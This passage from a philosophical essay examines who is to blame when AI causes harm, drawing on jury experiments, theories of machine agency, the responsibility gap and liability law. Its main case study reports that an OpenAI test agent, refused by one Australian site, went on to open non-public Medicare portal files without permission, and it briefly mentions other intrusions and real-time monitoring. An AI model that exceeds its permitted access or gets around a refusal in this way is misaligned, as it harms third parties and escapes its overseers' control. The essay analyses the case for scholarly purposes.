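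Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants learned a simple legal test of fault, then divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so more often for the manuscript and the lost data (nearly 40% of judgements) than for the kidnapping (16%) or the weight-loss plan (10%).

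The experimenters then said that the AI could not bear fault because it is not a legal person, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share went up. Some increase is unsurprising because the shares still had to add up to 100%, but in 26 judgements the victim or the user received more than they would have if the participant had scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. One participant had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, this participant gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company only 30%, so they had certainly not been blaming the AI as a stand-in for the company.

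At the end, participants rated how far the AI systems they used every day could plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. These ratings barely correlated with how much fault they gave the AI (0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). This fits poorly with Coeckelbergh's view that we hold things responsible because they appear to have minds, but it isn't decisive, because the questions were about everyday systems, not the ones in the stories. The training may also have encouraged participants to look for carelessness rather than for a mind.

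### Human-like presentation and a place on the staff

Other experiments vary the machine's appearance while keeping its conduct the same, which tests the worry about the two delivery robots more directly. Mello et al. gave 430 participants six descriptions of an AI home assistant that did good and bad things, and varied how human-like it seemed. Participants blamed the AI more when it seemed more human-like. Those who held the AI more responsible also tended to hold its maker less responsible (a strong correlation, −0.68). But this correlation is between participants' ratings, so it doesn't by itself show that making the assistant more human-like lowered the responsibility they assigned to the company.

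Wording alone seems to have a weaker effect. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", and in the other the program generated a dangerous recommendation. On average, students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 out of 100 in the first version and 49 in the second, and the company's at 72 and 69. However, in a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI, the first version raised the AI's rating among less experienced students and lowered the company's overall. Because the average ratings were so similar, these effects need to be confirmed in a larger study.

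In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a draft marked preliminary, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and had them check documents that contained deliberate errors. Some managers read that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and others that a human employee had. Across all the managers, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results.

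The label did matter for the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart of staff or workflows. When the documents came from an "AI employee" rather than an AI tool, these managers took 9 percentage points less accountability and gave the AI system 8 points more. They also caught fewer of the errors. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports these accountability figures without saying they apply only to this group, which makes the effect seem much more general than it was. The group is also fairly small, about 290 managers divided between three labels, and its members may differ from other managers in ways unrelated to the chart.

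Human-like presentation can therefore make people blame a machine more, and sometimes makes them accept less blame themselves. The evidence that it protects manufacturers is weaker, because the strong correlation doesn't establish a cause and the effect in the wording experiment was small.

### Whether people are right to blame machines

Experiments like these can show how people ascribe agency and blame, but not whether they are right to do so. If 36% of jurors give an AI some of the fault, it doesn't follow that the AI deserves any. Even if the figure were 90%, Floridi and Sanders could keep their theory and say that the jurors confuse the source of a harm with someone who deserves blame for it. Himma could keep his and simply say that the jurors are wrong.

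The experiments matter more for Coeckelbergh's account, because it starts from how machines appear to people. They show that the same machine can appear differently to different people. If a third of the jurors see an agent at fault and the rest do not, he has to say whose view counts, or accept that the AI is virtually responsible for some people and not for others. He does say that some perceptions are more adequate than others, but he can't identify those by counting the jurors on each side.

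Findings about how people assign blame can still give us a reason to distrust their judgments. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had still only asked the AI to make money. If the number of parts is irrelevant to what the user did wrong, at least one of these ratings must be mistaken. We need a moral argument, in addition to the experiment, to show that it is irrelevant.

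The same applies to advice based on such studies. Matthew Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that an AI can't be accountable because nobody can hire or fire it, so some human must be responsible. His claim would be no more or less true if every manager in the experiment had accepted full responsibility. His argument also isn't very good, since a company can stop using a program much as it can dismiss a clerk. Someone who agrees with his conclusion could argue instead that dismissal matters to the clerk while nothing matters to the program. But that is a claim about what the program is really like.

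## Who answers for harm under each account

The participants in experiments on blame mostly judged invented cases. A real one occurred in June 2026, when an artificial agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government website. The harm was small, but the case is well documented, and we can use it to examine who or what did wrong under each account, whom we may blame and what people should do about it.

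### The Medicare portal

The website offered statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent had to find information about public spending on medicine for an internal test. A minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case in parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* builds a timeline from them. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. This was early on 19 June in Australia and still 18 June in the United States.

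The agent looks more persistent in the timeline than in the government's first account. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that its contact with the institute appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The files the agent opened on the Medicare portal contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

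OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past test and training runs. It told the government on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the message after a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard of it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why government systems had not detected it.

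On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

In its response, announced on 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, whose full text it has not published, and promised an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

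Between August and September, OpenAI's staff knew what had happened and could have told the Australians, but did not. The agent had no part in that decision, so every account that covers blame can blame people at OpenAI for the delay. The accounts differ over blame for what happened in June.

### What the accounts say about June

| Account | Who or what did wrong | Whom we may blame | What people should do |
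|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | People, if anyone | OpenAI's staff, if they were careless | Question the staff, and penalise carelessness |
| Floridi and Sanders | The agent, as the source of the evil; perhaps also its creators | Only people | Modify, isolate or delete the agent |
| Verbeek | People and technology together | Only people | Change how people and technology work together |
| Johnson | Designers and users, by means of the artefact | Designers and users | Examine what they built and how they used it |
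| Magnani; van de Poel and Kroes | No answer | No answer | Protect what people value |
| Coeckelbergh | The agent, as far as it appears to be a moral agent; otherwise people | The agent "virtually", and its designers and users | Make OpenAI answer for the agent |

For Floridi and Sanders, the agent is accountable, which means only that it is the source of the evil. It seems to meet their criteria for agency, including adaptability in the sense that failure at one website changed what it did next. Its threshold function could count the non-public files it opened without permission, with a tolerance of zero. But Floridi and Sanders say that people agree on the tolerance in advance, and Services Australia did not know about the test. If only OpenAI had accepted the tolerance, it would show whether the agent met OpenAI's standards, not whether it treated the Australians acceptably.

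It is also unclear what people should modify or delete. If the agent is the single test run, it ended long before anyone noticed, so deleting it would achieve nothing. If the agent is the underlying model, the same tendencies can show up in other runs. OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, though some of it was public, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. A useful remedy therefore has to address the model and the conditions in which people run it.

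At the hearing, Kwon described a remedy that resembles Floridi and Sanders's "monitoring and modification". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unwanted contact with the internet. Kwon said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours.

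Verbeek's account directs attention to the whole arrangement, including the test, the portal and the staff who might have noticed the intrusion. Latour would probably call what happened a translation of goals, because a search for figures turned into an attempt to get past a refusal. This description helps in deciding what to repair. For example, the portal was an old system, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to move to a newer government platform.

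However, this description makes the portal's weakness and OpenAI's choices look alike, since both contributed to the result. Kwon suggested at the hearing that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, but a householder who should have bought a better lock does not take on any of the burglar's guilt. Verbeek can agree, since he doesn't spread blame along with agency, but he then needs another principle for deciding how much blame each person deserves.

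Johnson would have us assess the designer, the artefact and the user together. OpenAI was both designer and user, so it could not blame a customer. On her account, its statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" is not a complete defence, because OpenAI had built the agent to find answers and had chosen to run it without the usual safeguards. The test had a harmless purpose, though, so the charge would be carelessness rather than malice. Whether OpenAI was careless depends on what its staff had reason to expect in June. They could not have learned from the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, an American technology firm, which came in July.

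The accounts based on value help describe the harm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* calls Medicare a prized and trusted institution. The information the agent took has since become public, so the breach damaged trust, and the government's control over its own files, more than it damaged secrecy. But a clerk who opened the files would have done much the same damage, so knowing what people valued does not tell us who did wrong.

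Strangely, the agent apparently did not break the first law of Floridi's information ethics, law 0, by reading the files. Law 0 forbids causing entropy, such as by destroying or corrupting data, and reading a file does neither. OpenAI's review also found no evidence that the agent had deleted any data.

Coeckelbergh's account fits the way ministers spoke. Marles said the agent chose to "scale the fence", and Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as people might say of a person. But while it was opening the files, the agent did not appear to anyone at Services Australia, which learned of it from an email 12 weeks later. The impression of a stubborn intruder came from later reports and the ministers' own words. The ministers also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did not suggest reproaching the agent.

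### The responsibility gap

OpenAI's staff probably could not have predicted that this agent would open these files. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that such cases will leave some harms for which nobody is fairly open to blame. He is mainly concerned with machines that learn, because their makers no longer fix every step in advance. We can set out the argument in four steps:

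1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can foresee and control its conduct sufficiently.
2. The makers and operators of some learning machines cannot foresee or control their conduct sufficiently.
3. The machines themselves are not fit to bear responsibility.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines do.

Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ways of ascribing responsibility cannot close.

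One reply is to challenge the first premise, because people who use something unpredictable can be responsible for the risk even if they could not foresee the particular harm. Someone who keeps a tiger in a garden with a low fence is to blame if it bites a visitor, even without knowing whom it would bite or when. Johnson makes a similar point about people who release a program they do not fully understand.

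Large numbers make this reply stronger. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs. Suppose each run has a one in 100 million chance (an invented figure) of intruding somewhere, independently of the others. No engineer could say which runs would intrude, but in a billion runs the company should expect about ten intrusions, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000. A company can therefore be almost certain that some harm will happen even if it cannot foresee any particular case.

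The reply works best when the people involved took an unreasonable risk. If they tested the agent carefully, monitored it and had good reason to run it, they may have done nothing wrong even if it causes harm. We could still make them pay for the harm, as English law makes a tiger's keeper pay for injuries however careful the keeper was. But paying for damage is different from deserving blame. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, points out that people may still want to punish somebody when nobody is a suitable target. I doubt this wish shows that anything is missing, because people also want to punish somebody after some earthquakes.

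<br>

Another reply is that people can assign responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on the arrangements people make as well as on how complex the technology is.

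One objection is that agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. An innocent man who agrees to serve his brother's prison sentence is still innocent. The proposal is more convincing if what people accept in advance is a duty. OpenAI could name an engineer who must watch a test and stop it if the agent leaves the permitted websites. If she goes home early and the agent leaves them, she has neglected her duty, and we can blame her for that without claiming that she foresaw what the agent would do.

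Until now, nobody had clearly settled such duties. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged in October that they could choose whether to tell the victims of such a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia now plans to make reporting compulsory. That rule would have given OpenAI's staff much less freedom to decide in August that they needed more facts before telling the victims, though it would not have kept the agent out of the portal.

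### Whether naming the agent excuses its makers

Critics of machine agency worry that it lets a company such as OpenAI excuse itself by saying that the agent caused the harm. Floridi and Sanders reply that identifying the source of an evil is separate from deciding whom to blame, so naming a machine as the source excuses nobody. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Floridi goes further and proposes that when harm arises from many small contributions, we hold everyone who contributed responsible by default, whatever they intended.

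The reply is logically right. Saying that the toddler broke the vase does not show that the babysitter was watching. But the worry is also about how people react, and the experiment with the "AI employee" label gives it some support, though only among some of the managers. Floridi and Sanders welcome the reduced pressure to find a guilty human, but a company under investigation will naturally say that no human was guilty in its case.

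In Australia, the government still focused on the company despite talk of a rogue agent. Prime Minister Albanese complained to Altman and promised penalties for AI companies, and parliament questioned Kwon. One case involving an angry government and a rich foreign company cannot show that this will usually happen. A person whose benefit claim is refused by an agent has far less power than a government to make the agency behind it answer for the decision.

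A recommendation of the Australian review shows how the law could attribute harmful conduct to a model while holding a company criminally responsible. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a possible offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Floridi and Sanders could accept this description. So could Johnson, provided that "conduct" means only what the model does. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He compares the machine to a gun, a dangerous thing in somebody's hands, even though the offence refers to what the model itself does.

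### Forfeited carts and electronic persons

Under the former English rule of the *deodand*, an object or animal that caused a person's death was itself forfeit to the Crown, in principle for pious uses. In practice, a jury valued it and the owner paid that amount, even if the owner had done nothing wrong.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone explains how much of a thing its owner had to give up. If a man climbed the wheel of a standing cart, fell off and died, only the wheel was forfeit. If the cart was moving and ran him over, the owner lost the whole cart and its load, because their weight had made the wound worse. This rule carefully identifies a source of harm without claiming that a wheel can act or deserve blame.

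The deodand was a poor way of holding people responsible because the payment depended on the object's value rather than on how careless anyone had been. The owner of a knife used in a killing might owe a shilling, while the owner of a railway engine might owe a fortune. Juries began to use this against railway companies. After an accident near Sonning in 1841, one jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the train. Parliament abolished the rule in 1846, and in the same year it gave the families of people killed through somebody's fault a right to compensation. Liability now depended on a person's fault rather than on the object involved, and the money went to the bereaved instead of the Crown.

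In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore several options for robots that cause damage, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of *electronic persons*, responsible for compensating people for the damage they cause. This proposal concerns legal liability, and a legal person need not be a moral agent. The law already treats companies as persons for many purposes without settling whether they have minds.

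In 2018, a large group of specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that a company's legal personality is no model for a robot's, because people represent and direct a company. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability.

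Treating a robot as a legal person could leave the people it harms without full compensation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery company gives each robot a fund of €50,000, and one of them causes €2 million of damage. If the robot alone is liable, €1.95 million of the damage goes uncompensated. A lawmaker could prevent this by requiring better insurance or by making the company liable for the rest, but either measure would work just as well without calling the robot a person. When the European Parliament returned to liability for AI in 2020, it said that AI systems have no legal personality.

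### Software as a product

The European Union has since relied mainly on the liability of manufacturers. Its new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, replaces one from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

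This makes the responsibility gap much less important for compensation, because a manufacturer can owe money for a defect it did not foresee. A court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume the defect. But a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Matthias's worry about unforeseeable conduct therefore still applies under the directive, but much more narrowly, because a manufacturer cannot use this defence merely by showing that it did not expect the conduct.

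The directive would have done little to help Services Australia even if it had applied in Australia. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so it had arguably not placed a product on the market. The directive also compensates only individual people, and only for losses such as injury, damage to their property and the destruction of their private data, so an agency that lost control of some statistics for a morning would have no claim.
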